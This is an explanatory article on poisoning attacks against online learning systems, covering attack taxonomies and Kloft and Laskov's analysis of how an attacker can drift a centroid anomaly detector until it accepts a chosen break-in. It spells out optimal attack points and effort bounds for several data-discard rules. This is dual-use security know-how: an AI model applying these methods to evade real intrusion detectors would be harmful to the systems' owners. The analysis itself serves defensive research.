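# Attacks on online learning: drifting anomaly detectors and tampered learning algorithms

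## How online learners change, and what an attacker can reach

In online learning, a machine learning system keeps adjusting to new data for as long as it is in use. In much of machine learning, an algorithm works out a set of numbers from example data during training, and those numbers then stay fixed during use. An online learner instead learns from the data it meets in use. This suits spam filters and network monitors, because the traffic they watch keeps changing, but it also means that anyone who can send such a system data can influence what it learns. Researchers who study attacks on online learners examine how far that influence goes, and what happens when an attacker can gain access to the learning program itself.

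A small online shop might guard its web server with a simple anomaly detector, a system that learns what is normal and flags whatever lies too far from it. This one measures only the length of the address that a visitor's browser asks for. Ordinary requests average 80 characters, while a break-in attempt that hides commands in the address might need 300. The detector stores the average length of recent requests and flags any request whose address length differs from that average by more than 40 characters. The stored average is the detector's model, meaning what it has learned so far.

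Every night the detector drops the oldest day of traffic, adds the day that has just ended and computes the average again. The formula or code that turns the current model and new data into the next model is the update rule. The window is the number n of data points that the current model reflects. With 100,000 requests a day and a memory of seven days, n is 700,000. In symbols,

θₜ₊₁ = U(θₜ, Xₜ),

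where θₜ is the model on day t, Xₜ is the data in the window that night and U is the update rule. The detector can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a harmless request that it flags, and a false negative is a break-in attempt that it lets through.

Now suppose the shop adds a search page with filters, and honest requests grow to an average of 110 characters. This is concept drift, a genuine change over time in the data the learner models. A detector that never updated would flag every honest request above 120 characters, and the shopkeeper would soon switch it off. With nightly updates, the detector adapts to the longer requests within a week.

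It also gives an attacker a way to raise the limit. If an attacker supplies 10,000 of the 100,000 daily requests in the original traffic, all harmless and 118 characters long, none of them sets off an alarm. After seven days the average is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 118 = 83.8, and the upper limit has moved from 120 to 123.8. Requests of 123 characters now pass, so the attacker sends those next. A gradual change that an attacker produces to move the model is called adversarial drift. Marius Kloft and Pavel Laskov derived how far it can move a detector built on an average.

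Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, described this dilemma using a network intrusion detector as their example. Learning theory often assumes stationarity, which means that future data will follow the same distribution as the training data. Online learning relaxes the assumption so that the learner can follow long-term change. But a learner whose predictions change over time gives an adversary the chance to shape the change, and Barreno and colleagues warned that gradual attacks may be hard to detect. They expressed the trade-off through regularization, a standard statistical technique that penalises some models in advance:

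f* = argmin over f of [ Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λJ(f) ].

The sum measures how badly a candidate model f fits the data, J(f) is the penalty, and λ sets the penalty's weight. For the shop's detector, suppose the misfit is the squared distance of each request's length from the average m, and the penalty is the squared distance of m from a trusted starting value m₀. The best m is then (S + λm₀)/(n + λ), where S is the sum of all the lengths in the window. The penalty has the same effect as adding λ requests of length m₀ that nobody can tamper with. Setting λ = 700,000 halves the attacker's progress, so the average reaches 81.9 instead of 83.8. It also halves the response to the new search page. The average climbs to 95 when it should reach 110, and the detector keeps flagging honest customers' requests longer than 135 characters. In this simple case, any λ that slows the attacker slows honest adaptation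 in the same proportion.

### What the attacker can touch

The attacker in the example needs only a browser. Sending data is the weakest form of access, and online learning makes it unusually easy to get. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of machine-learning security, concludes that learning online often gives attackers more ways to poison a model, because new training points come from the environment in which the system runs. It also describes an attack by Perdisci and colleagues on Polygraph, a program that derived signatures of computer worms from network traffic. The attackers added noise to the worms' traffic, so Polygraph built its signatures from features with no lasting connection to the worm.

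An attacker who can write to the shop's stored logs can edit or delete honest requests as well as add his own. If staff mark past requests as "harmless" or "break-in", he can also swap the labels. Papernot and colleagues report that Biggio and colleagues degraded support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with a boundary, just by flipping about 40% of the training labels at random. Flipping about 30% did comparable damage when they started with the points that the model classified most confidently. All of these attacks, from sending requests to rewriting the logs, are forms of data poisoning, in which the attacker inserts or changes training data while the algorithm runs as written.

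Some learners use federated learning, which trains a model on data kept in many places. If the shop had fifty branches, each might compute a correction to the model from its own data and send only that correction to headquarters. A dishonest branch could then send a false correction that no real traffic would produce. This is called model poisoning, a term that also covers changing the model's stored numbers directly.

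Finally, an attacker may be able to change the code. One altered line could make the nightly update count each request from a certain network a hundred times, or skip any update that would move the average in a direction the attacker doesn't want. This kind of attack, called logic corruption, alters the learning algorithm itself and not only the data it receives.

In the formula, a data poisoner chooses part of Xₜ and leaves U alone. The attack works because U behaves as designed. Logic corruption replaces U, and the data may be untouched. In model poisoning, which lies between the two, the central code still runs as written, but the attacker has falsified part of what it combines or the θ it produces. A defender who suspects poisoned data can inspect the data or choose a rule that reacts less to extreme points, but neither precaution helps much if the attacker has rewritten the program that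 carries it out.

Poisoning the data and editing the update rule also differ in how much data the attacker must reach. Papernot and colleagues cite a theorem by Kearns and colleagues about an adversary who can modify a fraction β of the training data. No learning algorithm can guarantee an error rate of at most ε unless β ≤ ε/(1 + ε). Guaranteeing 90% accuracy (ε = 0.1) therefore requires the attacker's share to be at most about 9.1%. A data poisoner has to consider how much of the data he can reach, but this hardly matters to someone who edits the update rule, since every data point passes through it.

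Kloft and Laskov's attacker can only add data and cannot change the detector's update rule. As Papernot and colleagues describe the attack, he inserts points into the sliding window from which the detector recomputes its average, and he finds the best points by linear programming, which means maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. He needs to know how the detector works. Barreno and colleagues likewise treat the learning algorithm as public knowledge, as standard security practice recommends.

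Software bugs can blur the line between supplying data and tampering with the algorithm. In *Summoning Demons* (2017), the attacker can read the source code and control some of the inputs, but cannot stop honest users from supplying others, roughly like the shop's attacker. He looks for inputs that trigger faults in the implementation. If a fault lets him run his own code, he goes from controlling some inputs to controlling the whole system, including the update rule. With a lesser fault, such as a loss of precision in the arithmetic, the program still runs as written, but not as its designers intended. The weaker exploit may even suit him better, since it can help him stay unnoticed. It seems most natural to classify these attacks by what the attacker ends up controlling, but the loss-of-precision case does not fit neatly into either category.

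### The classification by Barreno and colleagues

Attacks differ in what the attacker can reach and in what he wants. Barreno and colleagues sorted them along three axes, including influence and specificity. On the influence axis, a causative attack alters training by influencing the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and looks for weaknesses in the existing learner, for instance by probing it with requests. This corresponds roughly to the later division between attacks at training time and attacks at deployment. The specificity axis runs from targeted attacks, which concern one point or a small set of points, to indiscriminate attacks, where any success will do.

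On the third axis, an integrity attack gets intrusions classified as normal, so it produces false negatives. An availability attack produces so many errors that the system becomes useless. Barreno and colleagues count both false negatives and false positives under availability, so the shorthand people sometimes use, "missed attacks or false alarms", is not quite right. For the shop, moving the limit until one particular 300-character break-in passes would be a causative, targeted integrity attack. Training the detector to reject so many honest customers that the shopkeeper turns it off would be a causative availability attack, and an indiscriminate one if the attacker did not care which customers were rejected.

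The scheme has two problems when applied to online learners. A request that probes the detector during the day may enter the training data that night, so one action can be both exploratory and causative. The definition of "causative" also covers only the training data, so the scheme has no proper place for an attacker who rewrites the update rule, even though he has altered the training.

### The term "logic corruption"

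The term "logic corruption" seems to come from Papernot and colleagues, who divided attempts to alter a model during training into two strategies. One alters the training data, by injecting new points or modifying existing ones. The other, logic corruption, tampers with the learning algorithm. They said little about it beyond noting that an adversary who can alter the learning logic also controls the model and is "very powerful and difficult to defend against".

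Two years later, Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, expanded the two strategies to three, listed in order of increasing access. In data injection, the attacker can add to the training set but has no access to the existing data or the algorithm. Data modification requires full access to the training data. In logic corruption, the attacker can "meddle with the learning algorithm". The wording stays close to that of Papernot and colleagues, including the remark about how hard a defence would be. However, Chakraborty and colleagues introduce the list by describing training attacks as ones that alter the dataset, which is not true of logic corruption.

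The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted the term "logic corruption" in a draft by Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019), *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*. They placed it under "direct poisoning", beside data injection and data manipulation, and their glossary credits the two earlier surveys for the definition. They classed the attack on a centroid model, the kind of detector that Kloft and Laskov studied, as data injection. They also treated "causative attack" as a synonym for poisoning, which extended Barreno and colleagues' term to cover tampering with code. But the defences they listed against poisoning, removing harmful training examples and using statistics that limit the effect of bad data, do not protect against altered code. NIST withdrew the draft in March 2023, when a successor replaced it.

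In the current NIST taxonomy, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the index of attacks has no entry for logic corruption. The ground it covered reappears in a list of six attacker capabilities:

- training data control, the power to insert or modify training samples;
- model control, the power over the model's parameters, which an attacker may use to plant a hidden trigger or to send malicious updates in federated learning;
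- testing data control, the power to alter the inputs of a model already in use;
- label limit, which records whether the attacker is barred from choosing the labels of his poisoned samples;
- source code control, the power to modify the code of the learning algorithm, including its random number generator and third-party libraries;
- query access, the power to submit inputs and see the answers.

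Separating source code control from model control is an improvement, because the two affect an online learner differently. If someone overwrites the shop's stored average but leaves the rule alone, the false value lasts only until the next nightly update, which recomputes the average from the requests in the window. An altered rule produces a false value again every night. Vassilev and colleagues connect source code control mainly with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trained model shows only when a chosen trigger is present. They single out the case where the owner outsources the training.

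| What the attacker does | Papernot and colleagues | Chakraborty and colleagues | Tabassi and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds training data | injection | data injection | data injection | training data control |
| Alters stored data or labels | modification | data modification | data manipulation | training data control |
| Sends false updates or changes parameters | no separate category | no separate category | no separate category | model control |
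| Changes the learning code | logic corruption | logic corruption | logic corruption | source code control |

Usage still varies. *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), a catalogue from AISI Japan, the government's AI safety institute, includes both "inputs for continuous learning" and the programs that train models in the training attack surface, but classifies tampering with those programs as model poisoning. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) keeps the older distinction without naming it. It describes poisoning as nearly always modifying the training data and sometimes involving control of part or all of the training procedure.

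An attack on the learning code is a form of logic corruption, which Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2021), in *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis*, call "the most dangerous ability" an attacker can have and "also the most improbable". The danger is easy to accept, but the improbability is hard to assess because they give no figures, their survey is about slipping malicious files past detectors, and they apply the term loosely to anyone with complete access to a model who changes its parameters or training settings. They are probably right about outsiders, but less so about an employee who already has permission to edit the training code or someone who maintains a library that the code depends on. The survey also reports that researchers have paid less attention to data poisoning because they consider an attacker's access to training data unlikely, but an attacker can add to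 the training data of a detector that learns from live web traffic by sending it a single request.

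## A centroid detector with unlimited and with limited memory

The shop's detector compares the length of each request with an average, which makes it a very small centroid detector. In general, a centroid detector describes each data point by d numbers, so that the point has a position in d-dimensional space. It computes the mean of past points,

c = (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n,

and flags a new point x if its distance ‖x − c‖ from this centre exceeds a fixed radius r. The accepted points fill a ball around the centre. In one dimension the ball is just an interval, which for the shop runs from 40 to 120 characters. Engineers have used such detectors on network intrusions, wireless sensor readings and jet engine vibrations, according to Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. A ball is a crude shape, but a kernel function, which implicitly maps the data into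 a space with more dimensions, allows the same method to enclose much more complicated regions.

Kloft and Laskov assume that the detector starts from a centre c₀ computed on clean data. It then adds each accepted point to the mean and discards each flagged one. The shop's detector had no such filter and averaged the whole day's traffic. Five thousand requests of 10,000 characters each would have raised its average from 80 to about 151 in one night, even though every one of them set off an alarm. The filter limits how far any single point can move the centre, but it also means that the detector never adapts if honest traffic jumps outside the ball all at once.

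The radius stays fixed throughout. Staff usually set this threshold by hand after looking at false alarms. A radius that adjusted itself would need complex update rules and would give the attacker a second parameter to poison.

The attacker wants the detector to accept a target A, a malicious point that currently lies outside the ball. He can still only add data, but he knows the algorithm and the current centre. Knowing the centre is a fairly realistic assumption, because someone who can watch traffic to the same service sees roughly the data that the detector learns from. For now, we also assume that every new point comes from him. Kloft and Laskov themselves call this assumption too pessimistic, and they later limit his share of the traffic.

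### The best point to send

To measure the attacker's progress, let a be the arrow of length 1 that points from the original centre towards the target:

a = (A − c₀)/‖A − c₀‖.

The relative displacement after i attack points is

Dᵢ = (cᵢ − c₀)·a / r.

The dot product measures how far the centre has moved towards the target, and dividing by r expresses that distance in radii. In the shop, the 300-character break-in lies 220 characters, or 5.5 radii, from the original centre. The edge of the ball reaches it once the centre has moved 4.5 radii, to 260 characters. A target k radii from the original centre always requires D = k − 1.

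Any point that the detector accepts has the form x = c + b, where b is an arrow no longer than r. If the new point has weight w in the updated mean, the centre moves by wb and D grows by w(b·a)/r. The dot product b·a equals the length of b times the cosine of the angle between b and a. It is largest when b has its full length r and points straight at the target, so the best attack point is

x = c + ra.

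This point lies on the edge of the ball, on the line from the centre to the target. A point halfway between the centre and the edge on that line makes half as much progress toward the target, and so does a point on the edge that is 60 degrees off course. A point beyond the edge makes no progress, because the detector rejects it. Each update moves the ball a little, and the attacker places his next point on the new edge.

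Kloft and Laskov call a strategy greedy-optimal if it makes the largest possible gain at every step. Here the greedy attack is also the best attack overall, although greedy strategies can be poor in the long run in other settings. The most that the i-th point can add depends only on its weight, wherever the earlier points went, so the largest total is the sum of the largest steps. This holds for a detector that keeps all its data and under one of the rules for discarding data described below.

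### Unlimited memory

The first analysis of this attack grew out of a system that Blaine Nelson and others at Berkeley had built to spot virus-infected computers from their outgoing email. The system included an anomaly detector trained on normal messages. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, recalls that the team never considered that the training data might contain malicious messages. That oversight led him to study poisoning, and he chose the ball-shaped detector because it was easier to analyse than the team's. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner*, credit the first analysis to Nelson's 2005 master's thesis and a 2006 paper by Nelson and Anthony Joseph, *Bounding an Attack's Complexity for a Simple Learning Model*.

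In their model the detector never discards an accepted point. It starts with n honest points, so after the i-th attack point the mean covers n + i points, and the newest has weight 1/(n + i). With the best attack, each new point therefore adds exactly that fraction of a radius:

Dᵢ = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i).

Each term 1/(n + k) is smaller than the area under the curve 1/x between n + k − 1 and n + k, because the curve lies above that height until the end of the interval. Adding up the areas from n to n + i gives

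Dᵢ ≤ ln(n + i) − ln(n) = ln(1 + i/n).

This is Theorem 3 in Kloft and Laskov's paper, which gives its own proof of the earlier result. Solving for i gives the attacker's minimum effort:

i ≥ n(exp(D) − 1).

With n = 1,000, a shift of 2 radii takes at least 6,389 attack points, and a shift of 5 radii takes at least 147,413. The bound is very close to the exact number, which is 6,393 for the shift of 2 radii when the fractions are added up one by one. The number of points needed grows exponentially with the shift because each accepted point stays in the mean forever and makes the centre harder to move.

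If the detector retrains only now and then, the attacker also has to decide how many points to send before each retraining. Barreno and colleagues point out that sending everything at once is a mistake, because a single retraining can never move the centre by more than one radius. With no limit on time, he does best to send one point per retraining. If he has only T retrainings, Nelson shows that the best plan enlarges the data set by the same factor each time, and the minimum effort becomes

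i ≥ n[(1 − D/T)^(−T) − 1].

For a shift of 2 radii with n = 1,000, the attacker therefore needs 26,000 points over three retrainings, 8,313 over ten and 6,540 over a hundred. Spreading the attack over more retrainings reduces the total, but never below the exponential bound. Nelson found that choosing the batch sizes involves the same mathematics as an old puzzle about stacking blocks so that the pile reaches as far as possible over an edge.

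Initial honest data make the detector much harder to shift. In the simplest version of the model, Barreno and colleagues gave the detector no such data, and the attacker could move its center the first radius with a single point. If the detector starts with n honest points, even a small shift requires a multiple of n attack points.

Nelson saw this as a positive result because it showed that a mean which accumulates filtered data is hard to poison. But he also saw that the growing weight of old data makes the mean just as slow to follow honest changes as to follow the attacker. Suppose the shop's detector had kept a full year of requests, 36.5 million of them, before the new search page raised the honest average to 110 characters. After a week of longer requests, its stored average would have risen only from 80 to 80.6. Kloft and Laskov reasonably say that keeping all the data "essentially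 defeats the main purpose of an online algorithm".

### A window of fixed size

A detector that keeps only n points must remove one whenever it accepts a new one. If x is the new point and x_old the outgoing one, the centre becomes

c′ = c + (x − x_old)/n.

Kloft and Laskov consider four rules for choosing x_old:

- oldest-out removes the point that arrived first;
- random-out removes a point chosen at random;
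- nearest-out removes the stored point closest to the new one;
- average-out removes a point's worth of weight at the centre itself, so x_old = c.

The first three rules need all n points in storage. Average-out needs only the centre, because its update simplifies to

c′ = (1 − 1/n)c + x/n.

Each update multiplies the weight of every earlier point by 1 − 1/n. A point that enters with weight 1/n has weight (1/n)(1 − 1/n)ᵏ after k further updates, so the centre is an exponentially weighted mean of past points. With n = 1,000, a point has lost half its weight after about 693 updates and 63% of it after 1,000. The "window" under this rule therefore has no sharp edge, and an old point never leaves the mean completely, although its effect soon becomes very small.

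The attack on average-out takes one line to work out. The attacker again sends x = c + ra, and the centre moves by

(x − c)/n = (r/n)a.

Every attack point adds exactly 1/n to the relative displacement, the thousandth as much as the first. Hence

Dᵢ = i/n,

which is Theorem 4 in the 2012 paper. With unlimited memory the weight of a new point shrinks as 1/(n + i), but here it stays at 1/n, and the attacker's effort grows only in proportion to the distance he wants to cover. For n = 1,000 the two results compare as follows.

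| Shift of the centre, in radii | Minimum attack points, unlimited memory | Attack points, average-out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 105 | 100 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 |

The contrast is large for distant targets and almost absent for close ones. This matters in practice because the web attacks that Kloft and Laskov later tested all lay less than a fifth of a radius outside the ball. The shop's target is distant and needs a shift of 4.5 radii, with n = 700,000. If the detector updated after every request and the attacker sent all 100,000 requests a day, the attack would take at least 623 days with unlimited memory, but 32 days with average-out.

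The attacker can go on indefinitely because the ball moves with its centre, so each success makes new points acceptable. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, study the same weighted-mean update against an attacker who watches every step before choosing his next point, and they compute guaranteed upper limits on the average damage he can do. In their model his points come from a set that does not move. If that set were the original ball around c₀, the best attack on average-out would achieve only

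Dᵢ = 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁱ,

which never reaches one radius. A shop could copy this by training only on requests that fall inside the original ball. But then honest traffic could not pull the centre further than one radius either.

Random-out protects no better than average-out. A randomly chosen stored point lies, on average, at the centre, so the expected displacement is again i/n, though a particular run may go somewhat faster or slower.

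For oldest-out, the rule that the shop uses, Kloft and Laskov give no formula. They observe that the attacker knows in advance which point will go, and that the analysis is similar. In the 2010 preprint of the same title, Kloft and Laskov (2010) wrote that the pessimistic result "remains valid for this case". The effort is indeed still proportional to the distance, but the arithmetic is worse for the defender than i/n. Let p be the outgoing point's own displacement towards the target, in radii. One attack point then changes the displacement to

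Dᵢ₊₁ = Dᵢ + (1 + Dᵢ − p)/n.

Under average-out, p equals Dᵢ and the gain is 1/n. Under oldest-out, the first n points removed are honest ones, for which p is zero on average, so each gain is (1 + Dᵢ)/n. The displacement therefore compounds, reaching about 1.72 radii after n attack points, compared with 1 under average-out.

Later, the detector drops the attacker's own early points, and the centre settles into moving 2 radii for every n points. At a steady pace, the mean of the last n points trails the newest by half the distance the centre moves in n points. The newest point is always one radius ahead of the centre, so that distance must be 2 radii. With n = 1,000, a shift of 2 radii takes about 1,160 points and a shift of 5 radii about 2,670, roughly half as many as with average-out. The shop's detector would accept the 300-character break-in in under three weeks.

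A defender can choose a larger n under any of these rules, which Kloft and Laskov suggest as a compromise. Doubling the window halves the attacker's speed, but it also doubles the time the detector takes to follow a legitimate change. The penalty λ in the shop's regularized detector involves the same trade-off.

### Replacing the nearest point

Nearest-out looks more promising. If the attacker sends the same point twice, the second copy replaces the first and the centre does not move. Attack points clustered near one edge of the ball would mostly replace one another, while the legitimate points elsewhere would stay and limit how far the centre moves. To make progress, the attacker has to choose a point according to which stored point it will replace.

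Kloft and Laskov solve this with Voronoi cells. The Voronoi cell of a stored point xⱼ is the region of space that lies closer to xⱼ than to any other stored point. A new point that lands in this cell removes xⱼ, and the centre then moves by (x − xⱼ)/n. For each cell, the attacker looks for the x that

- makes (x − xⱼ)·a as large as possible,
- lies in the cell of xⱼ, and
- lies within the ball, so that the detector accepts it.

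The best point is usually at a corner of the cell, or where the cell meets the edge of the ball. The attacker finds this point for each of the n cells, sends the one with the largest gain, and repeats the search with the updated data.

The calculation is easier than it may sound. The condition that x is closer to xⱼ than to another stored point xₖ is ‖x − xⱼ‖² ≤ ‖x − xₖ‖². When the squares are multiplied out, the term x·x appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves a linear condition:

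2(xₖ − xⱼ)·x ≤ xₖ·xₖ − xⱼ·xⱼ.

Only the ball contributes a quadratic condition, so the problem is slightly harder than the linear programming that Papernot and colleagues mention in their survey. Standard software still solves it efficiently. The attacker can also save time with a simpler test that rules out cells that cannot contain a better point than the best one found so far.

As the ball moves, the cell of a stored point may end up entirely outside it. No acceptable point can then land in that cell, so the stored point can never be replaced and slows every later step. To prevent this, the attacker has to watch for cells that are about to leave the ball and replace their points first, even when replacing another point would gain him more at that moment.

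This is also why a greedy attack may not be the best one against nearest-out. Each point the attacker adds affects which points he can remove later. Kloft and Laskov could not analyse the whole sequence, so they simulated the greedy attack instead. A cleverer attacker might do better, so the speeds they measured are a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve.

Each run started with n = 100 points from a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in d dimensions, with d between 2 and 100. Kloft and Laskov set the radius so that the detector was expected to flag at most 0.1% of innocent points. They picked a random attack direction, sent 500 attack points and averaged the results over 10 runs. For comparison, 500 points move an average-out detector by 5 radii, and a detector with unlimited memory by at most ln 6, or about 1.8 radii.

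The centre's displacement grew linearly, without the slowdown that unlimited memory produces. In a few dimensions the total shift was comparable to the 1.8 radii for unlimited memory, but this comparison makes nearest-out look more secure than it is, because linear growth eventually overtakes logarithmic growth. The centre moved faster as the number of dimensions rose. For the highest dimensions, the 2012 paper calls nearest-out "even less secure than the simple average-out learner". The conference version, Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, had said only that it approaches average-out's level of insecurity.

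Kloft and Laskov explain the effect of dimension with a rough argument about volume. Imagine that each of the n cells is a small ball of radius ρ, and that together they fill the detector's ball of radius r. Volume in d dimensions grows as the d-th power of the radius, so nρᵈ ≈ rᵈ, and

ρ ≈ r/n^(1/d).

An attack point can then lie about ρ away from the point it replaces. With 100 stored points, ρ is a tenth of r in 2 dimensions, three quarters of r in 16 dimensions and about 95% of r in 100 dimensions. It grows because the stored points are farther apart in higher dimensions, so the attacker can move farther from one before he enters the next cell.

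The picture is not literally possible, because a hundred balls of that size would overlap heavily inside the larger one. It also does not explain why nearest-out does worse than average-out, since ρ never exceeds r. Nearest-out probably does worse because the replaced point can lie behind the centre, as it does under oldest-out, and one step then gains more than a full radius.

Extra dimensions help the attacker only up to a limit. Kloft and Laskov prove that a best attack point always exists within the space spanned by the n stored points and the direction of attack, which has at most n + 1 dimensions. In the simulation, the attack's speed also levelled off once there were more dimensions than stored points. When there are fewer dimensions than that, a defender who adds measurements to a nearest-out detector to better distinguish attacks from honest traffic may also make it quicker to poison.

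## The centroid detector when the attacker supplies only part of the traffic

So far, the attacker has supplied every new data point. A real web server also keeps receiving honest requests, and these limit the attacker far more than any rule for discarding old data does. Kloft and Laskov use ν for the traffic fraction, which is the share of incoming training data that the attacker supplies. They showed that if ν is fixed below 1, the attacker can move the centre only a limited distance on average, however long the attack lasts.

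They reached this result with a method that Laskov and Kloft (2009), in *A framework for quantitative security analysis of machine learning*, had proposed for learning systems in general. It has four steps:

1. Describe the learner and the attack formally, including the attacker's goal, what he knows and which data he can change.
2. State the limits on him, such as his share of the traffic.
3. Find his best strategy, by proof or by numerical optimisation.
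4. Calculate a bound on what that strategy can achieve.

The results for full control leave out the second step. Kloft and Laskov argue that experiments alone cannot establish security, because security depends on what might happen, not only on what happens on average. They also doubt that any analysis could cover every attack on every learner, so they apply the four steps to one algorithm and one attack at a time.

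### Why honest data pull the centre back

In the new model, each incoming point is hostile with probability ν, independently of the others. Otherwise it is honest and comes from a fixed distribution whose mean is the original centre c₀. The detector uses the average-out rule, and we assume for now that it accepts every honest point, even one that is outside the ball because the ball has moved. The attacker's best point is still the one on the edge of the ball in the direction of the target, since his points don't affect the honest ones.

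Suppose the centre has already moved D radii towards the target. A hostile point lies one radius ahead of the centre and moves it forward by 1/n. An honest point lies, on average, at c₀, which is now D radii behind, so it moves the centre back by D/n. Weighting the two by how often they occur gives the expected change from one point to the next:

E(Dᵢ₊₁) − E(Dᵢ) = [ν − (1 − ν)E(Dᵢ)]/n.

The push stays the same throughout the attack, while the pull grows with the distance covered. They balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, which gives

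D = ν/(1 − ν).

Starting from zero, the expected displacement after i points is

E(Dᵢ) = [1 − (1 − (1 − ν)/n)ⁱ] · ν/(1 − ν),

where i now counts honest and hostile points together. The term in square brackets climbs towards 1 but never reaches it, so the expected displacement approaches ν/(1 − ν) and never exceeds it. With ν = 0.05 the ceiling is 0.053 radii. The attacker gets close to it quickly, however. With n = 1,000 he covers 95% of the distance after about 3,150 points, of which only about 158 are his.

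The ratio ν/(1 − ν) is the number of hostile requests per honest one. To move the centre by D radii, the attacker has to send at least D requests for every honest request. In the shop, an attacker with a tenth of the traffic sends one request for every nine honest ones, so he can raise the average by at most a ninth of a radius, or 4.4 characters. The upper limit then cannot rise above 124.4 characters. To get the 300-character break-in accepted, he would need 4.5 hostile requests per honest one, or 82% of the traffic.

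Kloft and Laskov prove the bound for average-out, and random-out matches it in expectation. The same limit applies to the shop's rule, oldest-out. Once the attack has settled, a share ν of the window lies one radius ahead of the centre and the rest lies, on average, at c₀, so D = ν(D + 1), which has the same solution. A detector with unlimited memory also approaches this limit, but it takes about 22,400 points to cover 95% of the distance in the example above. When honest data keep arriving, the window size and the choice among these three discard rules affect how quickly the attacker reaches the limit, but not the limit itself.

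For a target A, the attack therefore fails on average if

(‖A − c₀‖ − r)/r > ν/(1 − ν),

which is the same as ‖A − c₀‖ > r/(1 − ν). In the published paper the inequality after Corollary 9 points the other way and leaves out the radius of the ball. Read literally, it would make near targets safe and distant ones vulnerable.

The ceiling applies to an expected value, and Kloft and Laskov themselves say that security isn't about averages. In a particular run, chance can carry the centre past the ceiling, and the attacker needs to succeed only once. They partly address this with a bound on the variance that shrinks to zero as the run and the window grow. For ν = 0.05, the bound allows a long-run standard deviation of about 0.024 radii with n = 1,000, nearly half the ceiling of 0.053, but only about 0.0024 with n = 100,000. They also simulated the larger window, drawing honest points evenly from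 a disc, and the average of ten runs followed the predicted curve closely for 500,000 points.

Bose and colleagues found a more general way to derive such limits. In their model, too, each point is hostile with a fixed probability. They prove that for any function λ of the model, the long-run average damage is at most the largest possible value of

E[λ(next model)] − λ(current model) + damage(current model).

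The λ terms cancel over a long run because each step starts at the value where the previous one ended. The same argument works for the moving ball. For damage D and λ = nD/(1 − ν), the expression equals ν/(1 − ν) at every D when the attacker sends his best point, and the ceiling follows.

If the hostile points have to stay inside the original ball, the ceiling is ν, or 0.05, compared with 0.053 for the moving ball. Fixing the region from which the detector learns gains very little against an attacker with a small share of the traffic, although it helped greatly against one who supplied all of it. Bose and colleagues propose adding random noise to each update, which clearly reduced the error in the estimated mean in tests on 20-dimensional data. But they measure error in any direction, and Kloft and Laskov's attacker pushes the mean towards one chosen target. Noise that averages to zero does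 not change the expected shift towards that target, so it would probably do little against this attacker.

### When the detector rejects honest requests

The calculation assumes that the detector accepts every honest point, which becomes less plausible as the attack advances. Suppose the lengths of the shop's honest requests are spread evenly from 40 to 120 characters. Once the average has moved from 80 to 84, the detector accepts only lengths from 44 to 124, so it discards the shortest honest requests, which would have pulled the average back the most.

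In this example the average pull of an honest point falls from D to D(2 − D)/4, counting rejected points as zero. For small shifts, that is about half as strong. An attacker with a tenth of the traffic now moves the average by about 10 characters instead of 4.4. The pull peaks at a quarter of a radius, when D = 1, and then weakens as the ball moves further from the honest data. If the attacker has more than a fifth of the traffic, his push exceeds that maximum and the centre keeps moving indefinitely.

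Kloft and Laskov therefore add a second limit, a maximum α on the false positive rate, which is the share of honest points that the detector wrongly flags. The detector learns as usual while it accepts at least a share 1 − α of honest points. If it accepts fewer, it resets to a safe earlier state, which in the model is c₀. In the 2010 preprint, the detector also stops learning for a while after the reset. Axiom 10 in the published paper, which defines the reset, also has its inequality reversed, so that the detector would reset when it was working well.

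With α as the maximum, rejections can help the attacker in two ways. First, rejected points no longer pull the centre back, so the average pull may fall from D to (1 − α)D. Second, the honest points that remain may no longer average out at c₀, because the rejected ones tend to lie on the side away from the target. Every honest point lies within one radius of c₀, so this adds at most α to the average honest point's forward push. The push and the pull now balance at

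ν + (1 − ν)α = (1 − ν)(1 − α)D,

and the bound on the expected displacement becomes

E(Dᵢ) ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν))/((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

Setting α to zero gives the earlier bound. For ν = 0.05, the bound is 0.053 with α = 0 and 0.058 with α = 0.005, so tolerating a few false alarms weakens the guarantee only slightly. The reset may also stop the attack well before it reaches the bound. In the shop with evenly spread lengths, a maximum false-alarm rate of 0.5% would trigger the reset as soon as the average had moved by 0.4 characters.

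The proof also assumes that honest data are symmetric about c₀ along the line of attack. Otherwise the reset itself could move the centre closer to the target than honest data would have taken it. Kloft and Laskov note that some kernels break this symmetry, but they found that the bounds still fitted their web data well.

### Tests on recorded web traffic

For honest data, Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of web requests at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute. The recording contained 145,069 requests with an average length of 489 bytes, and they drew 2,950 of them at random. For the attacks, they used Metasploit, a toolkit for testing computer systems against known break-in methods. In a virtual network, they generated 69 attack instances from 20 exploits, which are inputs that make a vulnerable program run code of the attacker's choosing. They adjusted superficial details, such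 as the web addresses, to match the honest requests, so the detector could recognise an attack only by its harmful content.

Their detector counts how often each possible sequence of three bytes occurs in a request, which gives 256³, or about 16.8 million, dimensions. They scaled each list of counts to length one because large differences in request length otherwise made the detector inaccurate. Only about 250 combinations of the dimensions were needed to capture 99% of the variation among 1,000 requests. When trained on clean data, the detector scored 0.987 out of 1 on a measure of detection that considers only false positive rates below 1%.

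The theory doesn't account for the fact that the attacker's best point is a position in a space of byte counts, where there may be no valid request. Kloft and Laskov built approximations from material in ordinary requests. These can be conspicuously long, and they move the centre less than the ideal points would. The theory therefore overestimates the attacker, so its security guarantee is conservative.

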